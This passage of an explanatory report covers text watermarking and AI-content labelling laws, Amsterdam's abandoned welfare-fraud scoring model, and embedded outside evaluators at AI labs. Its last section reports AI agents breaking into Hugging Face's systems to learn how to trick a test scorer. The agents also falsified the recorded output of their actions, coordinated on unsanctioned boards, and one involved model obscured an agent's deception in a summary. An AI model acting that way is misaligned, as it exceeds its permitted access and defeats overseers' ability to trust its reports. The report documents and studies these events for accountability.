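A strict threshold also misses many watermarked texts, especially short ones, and editing makes this worse. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, calculate how much evidence survives when an editor replaces words at random. If the set of favoured words depends on the previous four words, each replacement spoils the evidence from that word and the next four. When the editor replaces a tenth of the words, the share of evidence that survives is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. In the example, the count would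 fall from 130 to about 118 and the z-score from 4.2 to 2.5, well below the threshold.

The table shows the same calculation for texts of other lengths, again assuming that 65 per cent of the words in an unedited watermarked text are favoured.

| Length in words | Average z-score, unedited | Texts missed, unedited | Texts missed after replacing a tenth of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 88% | 99% |
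| 200 | 4.2 | 41% | Over 90% |
| 400 | 6.0 | 2% | About 70% |
| 800 | 8.5 | Almost none | About 15% |

Real systems differ in strength, so these percentages illustrate the effect of length and don't measure any company's detector. But they show why care is needed with the threshold in the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to watermark texts longer than 200 tokens. Delbianco and colleagues found in their own simulation that texts of about this length may be too short for a firm conclusion after ordinary editing. They recommend that detectors report "inconclusive" when the evidence is weak.

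Text watermarks are also harder for outsiders to check than Content Credentials. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, anyone can use its free tool to check a file's credential, but the text detector is open only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, journalists and educational institutions, and to some businesses. A university could therefore test a student's essay, but the student could not. The code permits such restrictions while results may be misleading. The restrictions have a good reason, since a wrong result can damage someone's reputation, but they also mean that a person accused on the basis of a test may have to rely on the accuser's account of the result.

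*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) observes that the AI Act requires neither an independent audit of a company's watermark nor a shared method of evaluating it. Researchers with access to the detector could measure its error rates on texts whose origin they know, but the company decides whether they get access.

### Which generators add marks

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking duty took effect. They made at least two images with each, one from a deepfake prompt, and looked for metadata, watermarks and digital fingerprints. They found machine-readable marks in images from 19 of the generators, five of which marked only some of their images.

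Eight of the ten companies that used their own models added marks, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Many of those 40 relied on a few models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Both developers include a watermarking tool in their software, but the researchers could not find the watermark in the output of many systems built on their models. A developer's support for watermarks therefore has little effect if the companies using its models don't turn them on.

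Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems put one in the picture, and five of these let users remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. Companies have a commercial reason to allow this, since many customers don't want their pictures to look artificial.

Large developers have since expanded their marking. By December 2026, Anthropic had extended text watermarks to models as old as Claude Opus 3, although the mark may be unreliable on some older models under unusual settings. OpenAI began extending its marks to text in the EU in October. The 2025 figures are therefore out of date for the main companies, but they are still a reason for concern about the many small apps built on other companies' models.

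### What happens after upload

When the marketing team posts its picture on social media, the platform may compress the file and delete its metadata. Washington Post journalists made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. According to a copy of their report in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube displayed any sign of the video's origin.

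Indicator, a publication on digital deception, ran a larger test in 2025. It published 516 posts with AI-generated pictures and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, about a third. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, the highest share. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 pictures.

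Some failures came from platforms and generators using different forms of metadata. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, examined the March results. Instagram used a metadata field to recognise some pictures from Meta AI, which belongs to the same company, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise those pictures. Pinterest read OpenAI's C2PA record but not Google's. Viewers could therefore see no label even though each company could say it supported labelling.

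In the newest test, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) examined four platforms. In September 2026, they made 17 pictures and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded each one to every platform that accepted its format.

| Platform | Uploads | Labelled as AI within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
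| Total | 59 | 36 (61%) |

Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks, so missing marks explain only a few of the failures. For example, TikTok labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, although both had Content Credentials. Two months earlier, TikTok had announced that it was joining C2PA's steering committee (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026).

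Instagram appears to have improved greatly since March, but Indicator used different tools and many more files, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The September test was also small and used one simple prompt, for a person walking down a street.

The researchers then downloaded the files they could and checked them again. Most of the original marks had disappeared, and the only ones left were those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could detect. This supports the case for using watermarks as well as metadata. Someone who downloads the orchard picture and posts it elsewhere may also pass on a file that the next platform cannot recognise as AI-generated.

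To find out what users encounter, the team collected 10,722 posts on subjects such as floods, war and elections, and examined 500 by hand. Platforms had labelled only 33 per cent of the deepfakes the team identified, which had a median of 160,000 views. The team may have misjudged some posts, since identifying AI content by eye is uncertain. But a rate well below the 61 per cent in the upload test is plausible, because people who want to deceive have no reason to choose a tool that marks its output or to keep the mark.

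Small failures add up because a picture reaches viewers with a label only if the generator adds a mark, an editor keeps it, and a platform both reads it and displays a label. If each of these four steps worked 90 per cent of the time, only about 66 per cent of pictures (0.9⁴) would reach viewers with a label.

### Duties in the EU, California and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the systems' output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Deployers have a separate duty to visibly disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. According to Search Engine Journal, a hidden mark from the generator is not enough to meet this duty.

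The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out a voluntary way to comply. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Delbianco and colleagues explain that the code generally calls for two marks, signed metadata and a watermark, because neither is enough alone. Ordinary text needs only a watermark, since metadata doesn't survive copying and pasting. Signatories must also make their watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027. Following the code doesn't create the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, but companies that choose another method must justify it themselves.

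California's AI Transparency Act covers pictures, video and audio from generators with more than a million monthly users. It requires a hidden mark that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, and the company must offer a free public tool that detects the mark. China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden metadata.

| | EU | California | China |
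|---|---|---|---|
| When generators must add marks | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Does this include text? | Yes | No | Yes |
| When platforms must look for marks | No specific duty | 1 January 2027, for large platforms | 1 September 2025 |

A mark has no effect on viewers if platforms ignore it. The EU's Digital Services Act lists labels as one way for very large platforms to reduce the risks they create, but doesn't make them compulsory. From 2027, California will require large platforms to show users the available information on a file's origin, and will forbid them from knowingly removing it. Chinese platforms must check the metadata and label a post as AI-generated if they find a mark, possibly AI-generated if the user declares it, and suspected if they find other signs of AI.

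California's approach best fits the evidence from the upload tests because it places duties on both the generator and the platform and gives the public a way to check. Regulators could test compliance as the researchers did, by uploading marked files and counting the labels, without needing access to a company's records or models.

### Files without a mark

A missing mark does not show whether an image was made with AI. If someone used AI to make a picture of rats in a supermarket bakery and posted it without a mark, a checking program would find nothing, just as it would with a genuine photograph from an old phone. OpenAI's verification tool therefore gives no verdict when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark.

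Laws can't easily eliminate unmarked files, because anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the software that adds the mark. In 2025, Rijsbosch and colleagues tried five open models through Hugging Face's standard interface, and none produced a marked picture. From 2027, California will forbid websites from knowingly offering downloads of generators that don't add the required marks, but copies that people already have will keep working. Delbianco and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Zhang and others that, under broad assumptions, no watermark can withstand every capable attacker without reducing the quality of the content.

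The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* objects that OpenAI's marks do nothing about pictures from less scrupulous developers' tools. Defenders can reply that marks also help honest publishers who want people to recognise their work. In October 2026, the British government began a trial of Content Credentials on some of its own content. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes the trial as a way to help people spot trusted government content. The supermarket could likewise sign its real photographs and product recalls, so that a journalist could confirm that a recall notice came from the supermarket even if most other files online had no credentials.

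This is a good reason to sign official content, but a weaker reason to label AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labelling some AI content made people more likely to believe misleading AI content without a label. If platforms label the supermarket's orchard but miss the fake rats, people may find the rats more convincing. Platforms could reduce this risk by explaining that unlabelled content may also come from AI, though many people will not read the explanation.

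Marks can work as a technical standard because software can record a file's origin when it creates the file. It has no comparable fact to record about whether the content is safe or honest. A genuine photograph of rats in one shop, posted with the name of a different supermarket, could have a valid credential from the camera and still mislead people. An AI-generated advert showing an orchard would carry the AI label even though it deceives nobody about anything important.

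## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and the people it would judge

Some questions about an AI system have no technical answer, such as whether a city should give risk scores to people who apply for welfare. Multi-stakeholder oversight can give those people a say. Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed a scoring model called Smart Check and consulted a council of benefit recipients about it. The council told the city to stop, but the city continued for another 20 months, then abandoned the model after a live trial.

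Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw used a public records request to obtain several versions of the model and data on how it had treated applicants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the experiment, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the calculations.

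The city had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that drew up risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### How Smart Check selected people

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send doubtful ones to an investigator, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. The investigation may delay payments. According to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

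Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first selection of applicants to investigate. People would still investigate and make the final decision. The city hoped to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

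The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic so that staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes.

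This made the scores easy to explain, but not necessarily fair. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the prejudices of the people who had chosen whom to investigate. The city admitted that its label for these cases, "investigation-worthy", was open to subjective interpretation.

The city documented the project thoroughly. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and described the model's purpose, data and human checks in a public register. But documentation can go out of date. The register entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use but still says the model selects applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after dropping the model.

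Several advisers approved the project, including the consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission. Janssen (2025), in *De Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam*, describes the commission as an independent committee of experts in law, ethics and technology. The commission gave its advice in May 2023. According to the register, the live pilot had already begun in April, but Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June.

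### Four ways to measure a wrong flag

To test for bias, the city had to decide what equal treatment meant. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those who had done nothing wrong that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
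| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. New York's bias audits of hiring software use only the first kind of comparison.

Amsterdam chose the second measure, the share of each group that the model wrongly flags. The city reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so no group should bear more of that burden than another. This is a sensible choice for a welfare office, but it can mean that flags on one group are wrong more often than flags on the other. Suppose the model flags 35 of every 100 Dutch people and 50 of every 100 non-Dutch people, and wrongly flags 15 per 100 in each group. The burden is equal, but 43 per cent of the flags on Dutch people are wrong (15/35),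 compared with 30 per cent of those on non-Dutch people (15/50). The second measure and the fourth, the share of flags that are wrong, can both be equal across groups only if the model flags the same share of each group.

### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

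The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

The team then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose investigators had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as investigation-worthy. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, both groups have a weighted total of about 50 such cases. Cases that investigators cleared are weighted the opposite way, so each group still adds up to 100. A model trained on the weighted data should be less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk.

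After this correction, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests it was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents before the reweighting, which widened the gap. The city had not looked at whether applicants had children.

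Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that the model could be biased against people with particular combinations of characteristics. If it wrongly flagged 60 Dutch and 60 non-Dutch people from groups of equal size, it would satisfy the city's measure even if 50 of the 60 non-Dutch people were women. The city could test for that combination, but there are many others, and each added characteristic makes the groups smaller and harder to measure.

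### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without.

Smart Check flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. The share of investigations that found a problem barely changed. The model may therefore have found more cases, but only by investigating more people. If 40 per cent of investigations find a problem, increasing their number from 100 to 150 produces 20 more cases and 30 more needless inquiries.

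Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off score was too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. An error rate that looks tolerable when half the cases deserve investigation is much worse when few do. Suppose 30 of 1,000 Dutch applicants had made serious errors. If the model still flagged 25.9 per cent of people who had done nothing wrong, it would flag about 250 innocent people while finding at most 30 real cases. A higher cut-off would have reduced flags, but the model would also have missed more errors.

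The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain and may be partly due to chance. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 people in total. A 22 per cent gap would mean 44 women and 36 men, and an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about 43 per cent of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 400 people, a percentage gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 5 per cent of the time.

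The city gives a more favourable account on its research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam. It calls the bias analysis inconclusive and says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings, because more investigations with the same success rate must produce more needless ones. The journalists' version deserves more weight, since they published their code and data. But privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The city also couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

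A pilot that compared the model with caseworkers could have settled more of this. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, which would have allowed that comparison if the person had decided without seeing the model's score. The city could also have randomly assigned half the applications to caseworkers.

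### What the Participation Council objected to

The Participation Council, made up of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on work and welfare policy. Officials presented Smart Check to the Council in late 2021, but two more meetings did not persuade its members. In March 2022, before the first test revealed any bias, the Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued".

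Some of the Council's objections concerned errors that a test could find. For example, the model at that stage used applicants' year of birth, which the Council considered discriminatory. The city could remove the variable and measure whether the model still treated age groups differently.

The Council also thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. This objection would have applied even to a model with no bias and very few errors. A test can estimate how many fraudulent applications a model will find, but it can't determine how many people's private lives the city should be allowed to examine to find each one.

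Anke van der Vliet, a longtime Council member, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too, and added that the Council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such an algorithm could use similar data and mathematics for nearly the opposite purpose.

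The Council's hostility may not have been unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. The study found that offering a right of appeal increased their trust only slightly and did not overcome their basic rejection of the technology.

EU data protection law generally forbids significant decisions based solely on profiling unless a law permits them. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, explains that Dutch legislators deliberately created no general exception for profiling. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised that public bodies could still use risk profiles without a specific law if they met five conditions, including meaningful human involvement and checks for discrimination. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, considers this advice questionable,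 partly because human rights law imposes further requirements.

### How much influence the Council had

In response to the Council, the city removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and reduced the number of characteristics the model used. But it kept to its decision to continue. The Council stopped taking part after about six months, and the city moved on to testing.

In November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended ending the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would have rightly criticised him.

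Openresearch.amsterdam says that participation played a "crucial role" in the model's development and that the city council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. The first claim is fair for the choice of variables. But the alderman's stated reason for ending the pilot was a test result, and a good result would probably have led to more use of the model. De Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months to improve the model. The Participation Council's opposition may have made politicians more cautious, but nothing in the published record shows that it decided the outcome.

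According to the decision published by Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), the city council abolished the Participation Council on 24 January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly. There is no evidence that the Council's position on Smart Check prompted this. The abolition left welfare recipients without official representatives in the final debate on the model, when elected councillors confirmed the alderman's decision in April.

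### Axon's Taser drones

Axon, the US company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts. In 2019 the company followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on its body cameras. In 2022 the board considered a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers, and voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much broader plan to develop Taser drones that could be stationed in schools. Nine board members, a majority, resigned. Axon paused the project within days of announcing it.

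Neither Axon's board nor the Participation Council could block a project. Both organisations accepted advice that changed a product but overrode advice to abandon one they wanted, though Axon had given up a possible product in 2019. The Axon members had more leverage when they left because their resignations were public and embarrassed a company that had cited the board as evidence that it acted responsibly. The Participation Council's withdrawal attracted much less attention, and the city could point to approvals from other advisers.

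Neither arrangement fully meets Mueller and Yoo's definition of "multistakeholder", which requires shared authority. The influence of members who can only advise or resign depends on how much the organisation fears bad publicity.

### When participation can affect a decision

Smart Check had been in development for about two years when the Participation Council first saw it. By then the city had a team, a goal and a model, so the Council could most easily influence the list of variables. Elected councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the city had originally set for the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city was informing councillors rather than asking them to decide. If the city had consulted both groups in 2019, they could have discussed whether to look for suspicious applicants, simplify the forms or find people who were missing out on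 benefits.

People also need enough information to make specific objections. Officials explained the model's data and variables to the Participation Council, so its members could object to the use of year of birth. But the first test on recent applications came two months after the Council's letter. Useful consultation would have continued through the test results, including the uncomfortable ones about caseworkers. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, from the city's Openresearch.amsterdam, describes another project, for recognising objects in street images, in which a citizen panel takes part throughout development.

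A council's independence depends on who can appoint and remove its members. Amsterdam set up a successor to the Participation Council in 2025. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city executive must inform the new council in good time, provide staff support and expressly weigh its advice. These are improvements, but the executive also appoints the members, can dismiss them for serious reasons, and may ignore advice that arrives late, normally after six weeks. Former members of the old council can't join. The stated purpose of that rule is to give other people a turn, but it also excludes the members who learned from Smart Check.

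Finally, participation matters only if the decision can still change, but that doesn't require giving benefit recipients a veto. De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check, and residents who pay for welfare also have a legitimate interest in how the city checks applications. A reasonable compromise would require elected councillors to vote on a project before any live use if the affected group's representatives oppose its purpose. In Amsterdam, that would have forced a public debate in 2022 about whether the project's purpose was acceptable, which could not be settled by testing.

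### Failure or success

Critics such as de Zwart see Smart Check as showing that responsible AI can't fix a bad idea. The city used nearly every recommended safeguard and still produced a model that was neither clearly fair nor clearly better than its staff. It spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker and some colleagues thought the city could have used that money to hire people to contact residents personally. The safeguards may have prolonged the project, because each approval and bias test gave officials a reason to continue.

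The other interpretation is that the process worked. The city tested whether the model was fair and effective, could not convincingly show that it was either, and stopped using it after about 1,600 applications. Rotterdam had used a welfare-fraud model without testing whether it disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and suspended it only under outside pressure. Amsterdam also gave journalists unusual access to its work, so other cities can learn from the result.

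The second reading is more convincing about the testing. The live pilot exposed problems that the earlier tests had missed, and the city acted on them. The process was a much weaker way of deciding what to build, because the city put off the question of the model's purpose until it had a working model, and never really answered it. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept the model, even though the Participation Council's main objection would have been just as strong.

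The decision to stop also left caseworkers to judge applicants, although the city's own analysis had found the caseworkers to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". A city can reasonably demand strong evidence before introducing a system that will score every applicant, but it may keep the worse of the two options if it requires certainty about the model and not about its staff.

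In a 2024 letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would show how often ordinary applications contain errors, which the city can't learn by investigating only people it suspects. Amsterdam has also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

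## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a frontier model by prompting it shortly before its release. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside the companies. These embedded evaluators can also see unreleased models and internal records, and talk to staff.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that a test of the finished model comes too late to catch problems during training or internal use. Such a test also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model, or how staff respond when a monitor raises an alarm.

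### What each kind of access can show

An outsider can check only the claims for which the company provides the right kind of access.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | A claim this helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts and read the answers | "The model refuses to help build weapons" |
| Queries with safeguards off and reasoning visible | See what the model does when nothing blocks it | "The model is not able to help much" |
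| Weights and internals | Retrain the model and study its activations | "The model is not hiding an ability" |
| Logs and training records | Search for what the model did in real use | "No model has tried to evade our monitoring" |
| Staff and internal documents | Compare decisions with written policy | "We followed our safety framework" |

More access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with a model's weights might not know about a break-in that the model carried out last month, while an evaluator with the logs might be unable to rerun the model to find out why it did so.

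In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued early for giving evaluators deeper access. Evaluators with "black-box" access can only query the model, so they find a fault only if they try the right prompt. With the weights, they can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model hardest towards a forbidden answer, or briefly retrain it to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see code, data and internal test results. Companies worry that this could leak their secrets, so Casper and colleagues suggested safeguards such as having auditors work on the company's premises.

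Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, recommend black-box access as the minimum because it protects trade secrets and is easier to standardise. How much more access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. They compare an audit to a statistical test or a trial. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the company complies with the law, and judges whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. An auditor can compare a CV tool's scores for men and women without seeing its weights, but would probably need a frontier model's weights to show that it was hiding an ability.

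Thinking of an audit as a statistical test also shows why it matters who selects the evidence. Suppose a company has logs of 10 million runs, and an evaluator reads 3,000 of them at random without finding any misconduct. If one run in every 1,000 involved misconduct, the chance of missing it in the whole sample would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, although that still allows for nearly 10,000 cases. If the company had chosen the 3,000 runs, the evaluator couldn't draw this conclusion.

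*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time and rely substantially on what the company tells them. At the highest, they verify claims continuously, with methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. These labels would be useful because "independently evaluated" can describe an audit at either level. A system audited at a high level could still be dangerous, because the level would reflect only how thoroughly the auditors had checked.

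### What OpenAI's records added

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, investigated at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had believed one or two agents were responsible. The investigators counted about 700, out of some 1,200 that had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board.

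According to a summary of the report by Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, the records also showed that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Better protection for Hugging Face's data would therefore not remove the agents' reason to cheat, which came from the test and from how OpenAI had trained them.

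OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the main model involved was an internal prototype not intended for release. The investigators also estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. OpenAI used some of their findings in its own analysis, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

The investigation was limited almost entirely to 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI said in a presentation at a security conference that unsanctioned message boards had existed since May and that a compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July. Its scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators had planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI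 had not preserved about 10 per cent of the agents' logs.

In more than 7 per cent of the surviving transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified the recorded output of an action, though the cases the investigators saw were tests that were easy to notice. Because the team had so little time, it relied heavily on AI, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack. One AI-written summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

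For most purposes, nobody else can repeat the work. U.S. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the logs, and his office complained in a follow-up letter that the company did not release them. The public knows much more than it would from OpenAI's account alone, but it has to trust three people's reading of records that OpenAI selected.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm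 Accenture, but both have less access and more limited rights to publish than METR.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive. Transluce, a non-profit research lab and one of the four evaluators, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Another of the evaluators, Goodfire, is a company that studies the internals of AI models.

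| Evaluator and host | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments with employee-like access, by a team of six | METR publishes its results |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | Two reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and a planned test of its monitoring | METR publishes its results |
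| Transluce at OpenAI | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests; six weeks from early December | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The OpenAI pilots are fairly narrow, but each addresses an important question. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, which is the best protection against being shown only what the company wants it to see. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo has already reported that limits on its access may prevent a definite answer.

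**Redaction.** Neither company can veto a report, but both can remove confidential information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators can also tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential.

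Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. This would apply, for example, if an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but readers then learn only that some information is missing.

OpenAI can ask evaluators to postpone publication, for example while it fixes a weakness that attackers could use. It also receives Transluce's report before the public does. A complete version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. The committee is above OpenAI's management but still within the same organisation.

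METR took no payment for its work on the Hugging Face attack or for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, and Transluce takes none for its pilot. The companies do provide computing and model use, and METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth, at normal prices, during its six days at OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks more like contract work for OpenAI. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned down the offer.

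**Ending the arrangement.** Transluce's pilot ends automatically after six weeks, and Apollo's after four months. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Anthropic describes its commitment as ongoing, but no law requires it to keep METR inside the company. An evaluator can also leave, as Axon's ethics board members did, but would then lose the access that made its work useful.

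### A report with most of the evidence removed

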